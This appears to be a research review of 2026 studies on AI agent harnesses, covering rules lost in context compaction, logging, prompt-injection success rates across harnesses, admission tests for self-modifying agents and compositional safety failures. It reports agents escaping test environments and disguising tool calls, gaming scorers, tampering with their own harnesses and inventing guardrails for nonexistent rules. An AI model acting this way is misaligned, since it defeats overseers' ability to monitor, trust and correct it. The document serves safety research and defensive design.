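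The same study shows how to test for the cause of a violation. Chen gave GLM a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. With the rule put back and nothing else changed, the rate was zero. An overseer can run this test after an incident, but only with the exact text that the model read. Finding the cause doesn't settle who is responsible, which may be the developer who let the summariser drop rules or the company that put an important rule where the summariser could drop it.

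### What each log leaves out

HarnessBridge places a trained model on both sides of the acting model, so an overseer can be misled in both directions.

| What happened | Log of commands that ran | Log of what the model read and wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The controller dropped a rule against deleting files, and the model deleted one | A forbidden deletion | A routine deletion, with no sign of a rule |
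| The controller rejected a destructive command | Nothing | A destructive proposal |
| The model adopted a bad suggestion from the controller | A bad command, apparently the model's own idea | The suggestion, then the command |

The harness can keep the raw history, as in HarnessBridge (Wang et al.), but an overseer who relied on that history alone would wrongly blame the model in the table's first row. The history contains the rule, so the model would seem to have ignored it.

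Their formula for updating the history also adds only the filtered action, which is empty after a rejection. A log that followed the formula literally would omit the rejected command, which may be the best evidence of what the model was trying to do.

A log that covers both sides of the controller needs to record, at every step, the raw history, the edited history, the agent's proposed action, the controller's decision and feedback, the command that ran and its output, and the controller's version. This needn't take much storage, because an overseer can rebuild each edited history from the raw history and the controller's changes to it.

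With such a log, an overseer can check precisely what text reached the model. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) sets three conditions for a rule at the moment of decision: it must be present, it must be sound (the new wording permits nothing the original forbade), and it must still apply to the same people, objects and actions. A summary that turns "never email outside the company" into "be careful with outside email" meets the first condition but not the second. If the rules don't fit in the available space, the harness should stop instead of quietly dropping one.

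### How often instructions disappear

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. To prevent cheating, the first message banned copying the original, accessing the internet and wrapping the original in new code. The prompt for writing summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted an average of 1.93.

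Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.73 rules on average and those by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing 0.51, so part of the rise over time may reflect which models compacted often enough to reach a tenth summary. The lost rules don't explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed, because it began before the first compaction.

Task scores were of little use for detecting that compaction had removed a rule. For the two models with the longest context windows, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to performance. The agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover a lost rule that existed only in the conversation.

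Real coding sessions showed the same pattern. In 44 sessions, users had stated 269 requirements, and the next summary dropped 19% of them. The summaries dropped 6% of the descriptions of what to build, 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the instructions on what to leave alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report much heavier losses, with only 17% of instructions surviving on average. Their test was harsher because they inserted one instruction into a conversation of about 100,000 tokens, often made by joining unrelated conversations, and most of their summarisers were small open models. The 19% loss is probably a better guide to current coding products, and the 17% survival rate to what can happen when a small model writes the summary.

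Most instructions survive compaction if they are kept outside the summary. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' three main settings, a separate extractor that collects instructions and adds them back after compaction preserved over 90% of them. In Chen's version, the harness reinserts each rule word for word, which adds about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero in ordinary use, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Both methods work only for rules that someone has stated.

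HarnessBridge already has some of this protection, because the acting model receives the full system prompt and task at every step. Only rules that arrive later, such as in a file or a tool's output, are at risk.

Training a compressor could reduce or worsen these losses. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own summaries while it learns the task, and the method is now part of GLM-5.2's training. It raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified by 6.6 points, but that benchmark doesn't measure whether the summaries lose rules.

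### Testing weights and reading code

A small controller with fixed weights is easier to test than most parts of an agent. Developers can run HarnessBridge's 0.8-billion-parameter model on thousands of recorded histories without calling a large model or starting an environment. Wang and colleagues measured how often the controller summarises each type of turn, and the same set-up could measure how often it drops a planted rule.

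Such tests can only put an upper limit on how often a controller drops a rule. If it drops none in 3,000 independent test decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% per decision, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of dropping a rule at least once in a run of 100 decisions is nearly 10%. The calculation also assumes that the test histories resemble real ones. In HarnessBridge, at least, a rule missing from one view can return in the next.

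Another option is to restrict what the controller can decide, as Paul did with named settings. In an early pilot, one controller failed all of its first five tool-use tasks. The cause was easy to find. Before it had learned anything, the controller always picked the first combination on its list, which turned tools off. Named settings show what a controller chose, but not why its weights produced that choice.

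Code gives an overseer more to inspect. Fu and colleagues point out that running code leaves intermediate results that other software can read and store. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that people can compare two versions of a text or program directly, while explaining a difference between two sets of weights may take new experiments. Readable changes can still break things unexpectedly, as the edits in *Agentic Harness Engineering* did.

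### The same model in a different harness

*Boiling the Frog* (2026) argues that an agent's safety is a property of a model using a particular harness in a particular environment, and several measurements support this. Safety tests, however, often report results for the model alone.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 128 ordinary tasks, each with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, message or other material that the agent had to process. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded.

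| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

GLM-5.2 was over four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, although it completed 93–97% of the users' tasks in all three harnesses. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was safer in the other two harnesses. Average vulnerability still varied more across models (24% to 67%) than across harnesses (33% to 55%).

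Identifying a danger didn't reliably prevent harm either. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a danger in 92% of runs, and in at least 47% of runs it identified one and the attack still succeeded.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects in a preregistered study with 60,112 scored answers from six models. Two common harness designs changed average safety scores by less than one percentage point. A third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered them by 7.3 points. The effect of this third design varied by model. On a test of whether models flatter the user, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

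The third design usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the copies saw them, so part of the apparent change in safety may have come from the change in the question. Nobody could detect this change from the final answers alone. Gringras tested question answering, where a harness has less to control than when an agent can send emails or change settings, which may explain why the effects were smaller than in HarnessRisk.

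The harness has a larger effect when an attacker can keep trying. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an automated attacker that adapts its requests got GPT-5.5 to comply with 2% of harmful requests when the model was used directly, and with 38–60% when it ran inside a scientific agent harness. With simpler attacks, some harnesses made the same model safer. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) finds that outcomes depend more on the harness for stronger models, because weaker ones often cause harm in any harness.

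A model and harness that perform tasks well together still need to be tested together for safety. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness but did worse on safety.

These studies compare whole harnesses, so they don't isolate the effect of a trained controller. But they show that a safety result for one combination of model and harness may not hold for another. Replacing a controller's weights creates a new combination, even if the acting model stays the same.

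### What can change after the test

A test before deployment covers less as more of the system changes during use.

| What changes during use | Example | What the test still covers | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the controller's outputs | HarnessBridge | The same weights and code in similar situations | Unfamiliar situations or a new acting model |
| Text in memory or instructions | Claude Code's memory files | The code that saves and loads the text | The effects of text added later |
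| Tools, code or weights | An agent that writes and keeps its own tools | Safeguards that the agent can't edit | The revised parts and whatever relies on them |

A fixed controller can treat two similar histories differently without having changed. Wei and colleagues similarly say that compacting a history under fixed rules doesn't revise the harness, but learning reusable procedures does. The test remains relevant as long as the work stays similar. A new acting model makes it less relevant, partly because that model may show readout drift where the old one didn't.

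Accumulated text can change an agent's behaviour even when every weight and line of code matches the tested version. Wei and colleagues warn that a temporary workaround can become a standing rule, and that an instruction planted by an outsider can persist across tasks. People can read this text and compare it with earlier versions, though fewer will do so as it grows.

Components need new tests after they are revised. Wei and colleagues describe a plugin for the coding agent Codex that writes spreadsheet tools during a task and keeps them for later ones. Tool calls on the first task fell from 13 to 3. Each log entry therefore covers more work, and to understand it an overseer needs the version of the tool's code in use that day. Paul's controllers also need new tests while they are learning, because their weights change as the agent works.

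Old test results are weak evidence of how a revised part will behave, so each persistent change must pass its own admission test, a check outside the agent, before it takes effect. Undoing a bad change restores the software, but it can't unsend an email or bring back a missed medical appointment.

### A record of which safeguards were in force

In October 2026, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, proposed a standard description that would let people compare harnesses and reconstruct how one was set up. It has eight parts:

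- planning and the order of actions
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions and procedures
- the sandbox, which limits what the agent's code can reach
- permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking
- checks and logs
- retries, time limits and other details of running the agent.

The sandbox and permissions have separate entries because either can fail while the other works. An agent confined to one folder can still delete everything in that folder without approval. A buyer couldn't tell from a vendor's claim to have a "security layer" which of these protections exists.

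The proposal links five records. One describes the released product, and another lists which parts may change. For each run, the other three record the starting configuration, every material change, and the final configuration and outcome. The record of each change includes the old and new values, who or what requested it, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. Gertler and colleagues filled in an example from Claude Code's public documentation and found that it produces none of the three run records in this form, although its logs allow a partial reconstruction.

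Records like these would be useful. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how often its models compromised computer systems outside their assigned task. Replacing the research set-up with a production harness and system prompt could reduce that rate more than 100-fold. The figure applies to one evaluation, but a report of that evaluation naming only the model would omit most of what determined the result.

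A description of the controls establishes which ones were in force when something went wrong, but it doesn't block any action. It can also be false, since an agent able to switch off an approval step could leave that change out of a log it controls. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the log stored where the agent can't write and compared with independent observations.

Even a log in protected storage may be incomplete or record commands that differ from the ones that ran. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in July 2026, investigators found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls and that about 7% of the transcripts evaluated were false in places.

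The proposal would also miss a trained controller's individual decisions. It requires a record of changes to the configuration, but deliberately doesn't require one of every model output. The record would identify the controller's version and the general policy for compaction, but dropping one sentence on turn 60 changes neither. In a case like Yue's, the records from the start and end of the run could be identical even though the instruction had disappeared in between.

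## Testing changes one at a time before they are kept

An agent that can save instructions for itself can save bad ones, which then affect every later task. With an admission test, the agent can write a persistent change, but a program outside the agent controls whether it is kept. The test measures behaviour, so it could in principle also be applied to the new weights of a retrained controller, though so far researchers have mostly tried it on text and code.

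In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had four models each rewrite the harness they were running on, starting from 49 lines of code. Each new version had to run without crashing, but its score was not compared with the old version's. After five rounds, the harnesses written by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 5 points higher than the original on new tasks, but GPT-5.6 Luna's scored 9.23 points lower.

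Luna had added code that deleted old history, including customers' requests. Runs became longer because the model had lost information it needed. Luna attributed the longer runs to the model repeating useless attempts, and cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three more rounds. Comparing the old and new versions on a few customer service tasks would probably have exposed the problem early.

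### From a low score to a permanent rule

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that changes to a working agent must pass before they are kept. The model is frozen, and the agent adapts by writing rules in plain language, such as an instruction to check a file path before deleting anything. The harness has four stages: Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate.

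In the Detect stage, an evaluation service scores each turn from 0 to 1 for task completion and coherence. A low score early in a long task may only mean that the work is unfinished, so the harness follows the trend. It keeps the best score so far on each measure and raises a flag in either of two situations:

- the best score is below 0.5 and hasn't risen by at least 0.02 for 10 turns
- the current score is more than 0.15 below the best one.

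After a flag, the harness also scores the latest tool call and its arguments. If either score is below 0.5, the harness saves the session as a test case. Otherwise, the agent still gets a warning, but the session can't be used as evidence for a rule.

In the Notice stage, the harness writes the finding to a workspace outside the conversation before the next turn begins. In the Heal stage, the agent can read the notice, inspect the flagged turn and write a candidate rule.

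In the Validate stage, the harness replays up to three saved sessions with the same kind of failure, this time with the candidate rule in force. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions that scored well on at least one measure. For case i and measure j, the change is

Δⱼ(i) = score with the rule − original score

The harness keeps the rule only if both conditions hold:

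Δ_target(i) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure case i

Δⱼ(i) > −0.05 for every replayed case i and every measure j

A large improvement can't compensate for a loss elsewhere. This test is stricter than the one in Life-Harness, which compares total scores on a batch of tasks and would accept a change that fixed ten tasks and broke three. If the rule passes, the harness records the case, the measure and the improvement that justified keeping it, so a person can check the reason later.

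Scoring revisions before keeping them is an older idea. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, also does this, but it searches offline and has no protected cases. The Self-Healing Harness tests candidate rules while the agent is in use, so a rule can influence real tasks before its test has finished.

### A rule about refunds

Suppose a shop's customer service agent sometimes refunds the wrong order. It proposes a rule that it must always ask the customer to confirm the order number before a refund. The harness replays four sessions, with these invented results:

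| Replayed session | Measure | Original | With the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunded the wrong order | Correct arguments | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Agent refunded the wrong order | Correct arguments | 0.35 | 0.37 | +0.02 |
| Customer had one order | Task completion | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Customer had already given the number | Task completion | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

The first session alone satisfies the improvement condition. But in the last session, the customer has to repeat the order number and the conversation ends before the refund goes through. The loss of 0.15 exceeds the limit, so the harness rejects the rule.

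The agent can then propose a narrower rule: ask only when the customer has several orders and hasn't said which one to refund. If the loss in the last session shrinks to 0.03 and the first session still improves, the harness keeps this version.

### When the harness can't replay a session

Replaying a terminal task would mean rebuilding its whole environment for every candidate rule. Where replay is impossible or inconclusive, the Self-Healing Harness uses a forward trial. It compares p₀, the share of sessions with the failure before the rule, with p̂, the share in the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if

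p̂ = 0 or p̂ ≤ p₀ − 0.05

If there is no earlier history, the harness sets p₀ to 1, so a single session without the failure is enough for a rule to pass. For a failure that affects half of all sessions, a rule that does nothing would pass seven times out of eight. Even with p₀ correctly set to 0.5, that rule would pass half the time. The forward trial also has no protected cases, so it can't detect whether a rule damages anything else.

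On Terminal-Bench, where the harness could use only forward trials, it accepted all 70 proposed rules.

A rule against a failure that never occurs passes a forward trial automatically, and models sometimes propose such rules. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of a simple board game in which every move was marked as legal. The models could add checks to the harness but should have added none. When the records happened to include moves to the same square, the models added a check for a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had never happened. Without such a pattern, they did so in none of 60 runs. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 runs.

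The Self-Healing Harness requires a flag before the agent proposes a repair, but the flag can be wrong. During development, the models that scored AppWorld sessions penalised the agent for consulting its own rules and notices, and gave 31 unjustified zeros. If a false alarm doesn't recur in the next three sessions, a rule written in response to it will pass the test.

### Fixes that damaged something else

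Tayebati and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with the same agent inside the Self-Healing Harness. They used AppWorld, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with separate airline and retail tasks. They ran four models on four sets of tasks, which gave 16 matched pairs, with four attempts at each task.

The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. Among the proposals decided by replay, it accepted 420 and rejected 383. Of those rejected, 211 had improved on the failure that prompted them, so a test of that failure alone would have accepted them. But each also lowered a score that had previously been good, and in one case task completion fell by 0.60.

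About a third of the 631 rules that improved their target failed because they caused damage elsewhere. This is the study's strongest argument for an admission test, because it depends only on the proposed rules and not on whether the agent's overall performance improved.

Some of the apparent damage could be noise, though. The harness picks failure cases for their low scores and protected measures for their high scores, then compares each replay with the original score. An agent's performance varies between runs, so low scores will tend to rise on a second attempt and high ones to fall. A rule with no effect could therefore appear to fix its target and damage something else.

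The number of comparisons makes this worse. Five sessions with four measures each give a rule 20 chances to fail. If each measurement had an independent 5% chance of dropping by 0.05 through noise alone, the harness would reject 64% of harmless rules. Replaying the same sessions without the new rule would show how often noise alone causes a rejection. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether repeated replays give the same verdict.

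The test can also miss real damage. It replays at most two protected cases and doesn't choose them for their relevance to the rule. The harness saves sessions only after something has gone wrong, so a type of task that has always gone well may have no protection.

In a later stage of Xu's experiment, a small sample of old tasks failed to expose a harmful edit. GPT-5.6 Sol revised its harness after seeing new tasks along with 20 it had solved before. Its last edit added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible, but none of the 20 old tasks belonged to that category. The GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38.

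It is also unclear how many accepted rules passed a check for damage. Tayebati and colleagues say that forward trials decided every proposal that replay didn't, which would include about two thirds of the accepted rules. But their separate count of validation events seems to include too few forward trials for that to be true.

### Small gains and extra costs

The average task-completion score, which gives partial credit, was higher with the Self-Healing Harness in all 16 pairs. The table shows the gains averaged over the four models.

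| Benchmark | Tasks | Rules kept | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 168 | 230 of 594 | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 | 70 of 70 | 6.6 |
| τ²-bench airline | 50 | 211 of 422 | 1.9 |
| τ²-bench retail | 114 | 733 of 1,220 | 2.2 |

Only two of the 16 gains have a 95% interval that excludes zero: 2.2 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra (0.6 to 4.0) and 3.2 points on retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 (0.3 to 6.1). The largest gains are on Terminal-Bench, but they are very uncertain because they come from only ten tasks. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why all 16 results were gains, even allowing for different models having worked on the same tasks.

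The gains may not come from the admission test. The ordinary agent worked without saved rules or warnings, and the agent in the Self-Healing Harness also took up to 1.8 more turns per attempt. A fairer comparison would use the same harness but adopt every proposed rule immediately. Tayebati and colleagues designed this experiment but didn't run it.

The harness raised total costs by 72%, including the cost of writing repairs. Attempts took roughly two to nine times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for its scores after each turn.

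Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, compared tested and untested revisions more directly, on a small set of software bugs. Their starting harness solved 2 of 40 held-out bugs with Gemini 3.8 Flash. An unrestricted rewrite of all four modules raised this to 17. Revising one module at a time and keeping only the revisions that passed a validation test raised it to 16, with about a tenth of the tokens per task.

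An increase in the turn limit from 12 to 18 failed the validation test. With this edit, the harness solved more development tasks, but it solved fewer of the eight validation tasks and exceeded the token budget. When Shah and Kathrotia moved the finished harnesses to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, the harness whose edits had been tested solved 15 bugs and the untested one solved 12.

These differences in solved bugs are too small to favour either method. The token saving is large, but only the tested revisions had a token budget, and the search for them used 100 runs, compared with 24 for the rewrite. The experiment therefore supports the procedure as a whole but does not show how much the test contributed.

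### Revisions that make an agent safer

The Self-Healing Harness measures only task performance, so its admission test could accept a rule that makes an agent faster by skipping a privacy check. The test could also include safety scores.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, revised a harness specifically for safety. A language model reads records of ordinary tasks, malicious requests and tasks with hostile instructions hidden in web pages or tool outputs. It then proposes a change to one part of the harness, such as the safety prompt or the collection of short procedures that Mao and colleagues call skills. They test the old harness H and the new one H′ on the same tasks and accept the change only if

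J(H′) ≥ J(H) + δ

and safety, performance on ordinary tasks and quality of execution don't get worse. J is the average reward and δ is the minimum improvement. Testing both versions on the same tasks avoids much of the bias that comes from comparing a replay with an unusually good or bad original run. Mao and colleagues also store each accepted change as a separate version, with its evidence and the information needed to undo it.

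The reward is for completing ordinary tasks and for avoiding harm on malicious requests. For tasks with hidden instructions, it covers both completion and avoiding harm, with an extra term for achieving both together, so refusing everything isn't a good strategy.

In one hotel booking example, a review page contained a planted recommendation for a different hotel. The original agent booked the right hotel but repeated the recommendation. With a skill for treating outside text as evidence and not as instructions, the agent identified the recommendation as unexpected and ignored it.

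The results below are for two small models with frozen weights. AgentHarm tests responses to malicious requests and scores harm from 0 to 100. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test resistance to hidden instructions.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B, before → after | Qwen3-4B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score | 56.5 → 16.8 | 35.0 → 15.2 |
| AgentHarm, score on harmless tasks | 83.1 → 77.5 | 43.6 → 50.5 |
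| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 2.4% → 0.9% | 13.4% → 2.0% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 59.8% → 65.0% | 44.3% → 49.5% |
| AgentDyn, successful attacks | 6.9% → 4.4% | 19.6% → 5.8% |
| AgentDyn, ordinary tasks completed | 15.0% → 18.3% | 20.0% → 15.0% |

Every safety measure in the table improved, so adapting a harness can make an agent safer. But the "before" column is for a harness with no skills, so these gains include the effect of the skills that Mao and colleagues started with. Qwen3.5-4B had a harm score of 30.6 when they gave it only the general skills, which stayed the same while the collection grew from 26 skills to 47. About two thirds of the fall in the harm score therefore seems to come from the general skills, and at most 14 points from later revisions.

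Accepted changes also slightly increased the number of runs that were safe but incomplete. When Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B's weights as well, the harm score fell further, to 12.3, but the score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell to 71.3, almost 12 points below the original. Their claim that the method doesn't sacrifice capability fits the AgentDojo results better than this AgentHarm result.

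### Higher scores without better work

An admission test can accept a flawed change if its scores are unreliable. *HarnessX* rejects any revision that breaks a task the agent had already solved. One revision passed this test and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on GAIA from 74.8% to 79.6%. The run records later showed that most of the newly solved tasks came from better retrieval, but the agent had passed some by exploiting regularities in the answer format that the scorer accepted. A later revision limited the new tool to tasks where a second source could confirm the answer.

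Protected cases can't detect this kind of problem, because no score gets worse. Finding it requires reading how the agent earned the higher score.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to examine published records from five self-improving systems. They looked for revisions that, intentionally or not, distorted how a system measured or recorded its results or broke other integrity rules. The share of rounds with at least one such finding ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%, and the problems often persisted in the best agent's ancestry.

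These percentages are rough because they depend on one model's judgement. In a test with planted problems, the auditor found about three quarters of them and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. A round with many edits could therefore easily produce at least one false alarm.

### What the agent shouldn't be able to edit

Tayebati and colleagues put the scoring service, the admission test, the saved sessions and the record of accepted rules beyond the agent's reach. They also assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the test. An agent that did try could store instructions elsewhere, or write a rule whose harm none of the measures would detect. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their tool calls in July 2026, so developers can't assume that agents will cooperate.

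Shah and Kathrotia propose a general boundary under which the editable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. The table combines this boundary with the one in the Self-Healing Harness.

| Part to keep outside | Risk if the agent can edit it |
|---|---|
| Admission test and thresholds | The agent can approve its own changes |
| Scoring code and hidden tests | Scores can rise without better work |
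| Saved test sessions | The agent can remove cases that its change would fail |
| Logs and version history | Overseers may be unable to find or undo a change |
| Permissions and sandbox | A change can give the agent more access |

In Xu's experiment, the agent had a lot of freedom despite this separation. It could rewrite any part of its harness, but a fixed program outside the harness called the model, ran the commands and recorded everything. A check also rejected edits to anything outside the harness. Each run was in an isolated sandbox, and the agent had very limited internet access while revising its code.

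During evaluations, Xu added the reference answers and grading tests only after the agent had finished. A script then searched the records for signs of cheating, and other agents reviewed the runs it flagged. A confirmed case would have scored zero, but the reviewers found none. These safeguards did not stop Luna's harmful edits, because protecting the scores from cheating helps screen out bad changes only if someone compares the scores before accepting a change.

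Written instructions aren't a reliable substitute for controls that software enforces, because the model can ignore them. In one small comparison by Shah and Kathrotia, the harness had a written rule against finishing with an empty or untested change. The agent broke this rule in 6 of 20 runs on one code repository, while 3 of 20 runs ended this way without the rule. When code blocked such exits, no runs with the same model ended this way.

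Shah and Kathrotia also recommend never giving a revised harness more access than its predecessor. They recommend treating saved memories as untrusted input and retesting archived versions whenever safety rules change. Otherwise, a restored version could keep a good score from tests run under weaker rules.

A trained controller that keeps learning counts as an editable part of the system, even if the acting model can't change it. It shouldn't produce the only logs or scores used to judge its own updates. For example, a compressor that drops a safety rule could also drop it from the record used to test whether an update should be kept, so the test needs the raw history. Even with that history, testing changes one at a time can miss conflicts between changes that pass separately.

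## Changes that are safe alone and unsafe together

Suppose an agent's harness contains a rule that members of an authorised group may use any bank account on a list. An update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and a separate update to memory adds a new account to the list. Neither update alone lets Bob use the new account, because he must be in the group and the account must be on the list. With both updates, he can use it, although nobody decided to give him access.

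The example comes from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which defines a compositional safety failure as unsafe behaviour that appears only when two or more changes, each safe and useful alone, are active together. An admission test could easily accept both updates. Even testing the memory update with the prompt update already in place would reveal the problem only if a test task involved both Bob and the new account.

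### Four runs for each pair of updates

Zhang and colleagues looked for these failures between updates to different parts of a harness: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. The updates came from published self-improvement methods, without any attacker's influence. The researchers ran the acting model on each request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both.

A case was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and could still do the requested task with each update alone. Without this rule, a failure caused by one update by itself would count as a failure of the combination. When the fourth run was unsafe, the researchers also examined the tool calls and their effects for evidence that the combination was responsible.

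| Benchmark | Cases tested | Eligible | Unsafe with both updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The rates differ largely because the researchers built the cases differently. All 600 AgentDojo cases use variants of one banking request, to calculate a refund, and combine the same new tool with one of ten memory or prompt updates. The 22 failures could therefore come from a few bad combinations that recur across similar requests. Agent Security Bench covers 47 tasks for ten kinds of agent, from finance to aerospace, so many of its combinations are largely unrelated. The researchers also screened the Agent Security Bench updates beforehand and rejected 61 of 235 sets, for example because the agent had used the new tool when it had no reason to. Agent-SafetyBench had only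 11 eligible cases, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

These figures show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in real products. Chance could also explain some of them, because Zhang and colleagues don't report running any configuration more than once. If an agent misused a new tool in 1.5% of runs whatever else had changed, Agent Security Bench would show about the same failure rate. The examination of tool calls makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

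All the results come from one acting model, Qwen3-32B. A stronger model might detect that Bob shouldn't have access, or might be better at using a permission nobody meant to grant. An attacker who planted two updates that each look harmless could also do more damage than these accidental combinations.

Some failures occur only when three updates are combined. To find these, the researchers ran all eight on/off combinations of the three updates and counted a failure with all three on only if the other seven runs were acceptable. They found 15 failures in 138 eligible cases on AgentDojo and 3 in 578 on Agent Security Bench. Testing the updates only in pairs would have missed all 18.

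Zhang and colleagues didn't include trained controllers, but a controller could contribute to the same kind of failure. In an invented example, one update moves a rule against deleting customer records from the system prompt to a file that the agent reads at the start of each task. This is safe as long as the compressor keeps the file's contents. Another update retrains the compressor to drop old file contents sooner, which is safe as long as the rules are in the system prompt. With both updates, the compressor drops the rule partway through a long task.

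### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose each of the three parts of the harness contains n items, such as n memories, n prompts or skills, and n tools. There are three ways to choose two of the parts, each giving n² pairs, and n³ ways to take one item from every part. The total is

3n² + n³

For n = 10, that is 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 combinations, and for n = 20 it is 9,200. The work also starts again with every update. Adding one memory to a harness with ten prompts or skills and ten tools creates (1 + 10)² − 1 = 120 new combinations, and each may be dangerous only for certain requests.

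Even this count is too low, because it leaves out combinations with two items from the same part. Two memories and a tool could also be dangerous together.

### Checking combinations as they become active

Only a few of these combinations matter in any one run, so Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a map of which items might affect each other. The map is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items, so it can represent a danger that arises only when three updates are combined.

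When the harness changes, the system searches the map within three steps of the new item and proposes combinations that include it. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, discards the implausible ones. During a run, the monitor tracks which items are active, such as a memory the agent has retrieved or a tool it can call. Once every item in a listed combination is active for the same decision, a safety checker examines the proposed action and can block it before it takes effect. The monitor runs at the same point as HarnessBridge's action filter, but it is meant to catch dangerous actions rather than wasted turns.

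| Benchmark | Failures with no monitor | Failures with the monitor | Failures when checking every action | Share of actions the monitor checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 2 | 1 | 33.6% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 1 | 0 | 24.6% |

The monitor reduced total failures from 43 to 3. It added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. The remaining failure rate was at most 1.27% on any benchmark, but the true rate could be higher, since a result of 0 failures in 11 is compatible with a true rate as high as 24%.

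A more serious limitation is that the safety checker uses the same criterion as the benchmark that scores it. A company deploying an agent has no definition of every unsafe action, so its checker would probably make more mistakes. Even with the benchmark's criterion, the checker missed one failure on AgentDojo when it checked every action.

The monitor can also miss a combination that isn't on its map. Searching only two steps from each new item left four failures on AgentDojo instead of two. Searching four steps still left two and raised the share of actions checked to 47.6%. Because the monitor evaluates each decision separately, it could also miss harm that builds up over several individually acceptable actions. Three-way failures were a reason for using a hypergraph, but the reported tests of the monitor cover only pairs.

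The monitor's effect on ordinary work is unclear. With both updates and the monitor, the agent completed the task in 59.2% of the eligible AgentDojo cases, compared with all of them when it had either update alone. Checking every action gave a similar rate of 58.6%. There is no figure for both updates without a monitor, so either the updates or the safety checks could have caused the drop.

### Five accepted changes before a collapse

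Many small changes of the same kind can also add up to a dangerous combination. Besides protecting tasks the agent has already solved, HarnessX checks that each revision has a complete description and that any new code runs. A language model also reviews the proposals, but it can't override these checks.

In one experiment, *HarnessX* revised a customer service agent for a telecom company, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the acting model. The system added a reminder about the company's rules in each of rounds 2 to 6. The score rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as newer reminders began to conflict with older ones. A sixth reminder, in round 7, lowered the score to 80.7%. The reviewing model had flagged that the first five changes were all of the same type, but it approved the sixth because most of the benefits predicted for the earlier changes had appeared.

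The developers blame their measure of success, pass@2, which hides a gradual decline because it counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds 95% of the time and five changes each lower that rate by 5 points, it falls to 70%, but pass@2 falls only from 99.8% to 91%.

But some of the damage was visible before the collapse. The percentages imply 114 tasks, so six tasks the agent had solved in round 4 were failing by round 6. HarnessX treats a change of up to 5% between rounds as noise, so it could have missed two smaller losses in a row. Comparing each round with the best earlier one would have revealed the decline. By round 9, the system had replaced the accumulated reminders with a different design, and the score had recovered to 99.1%.

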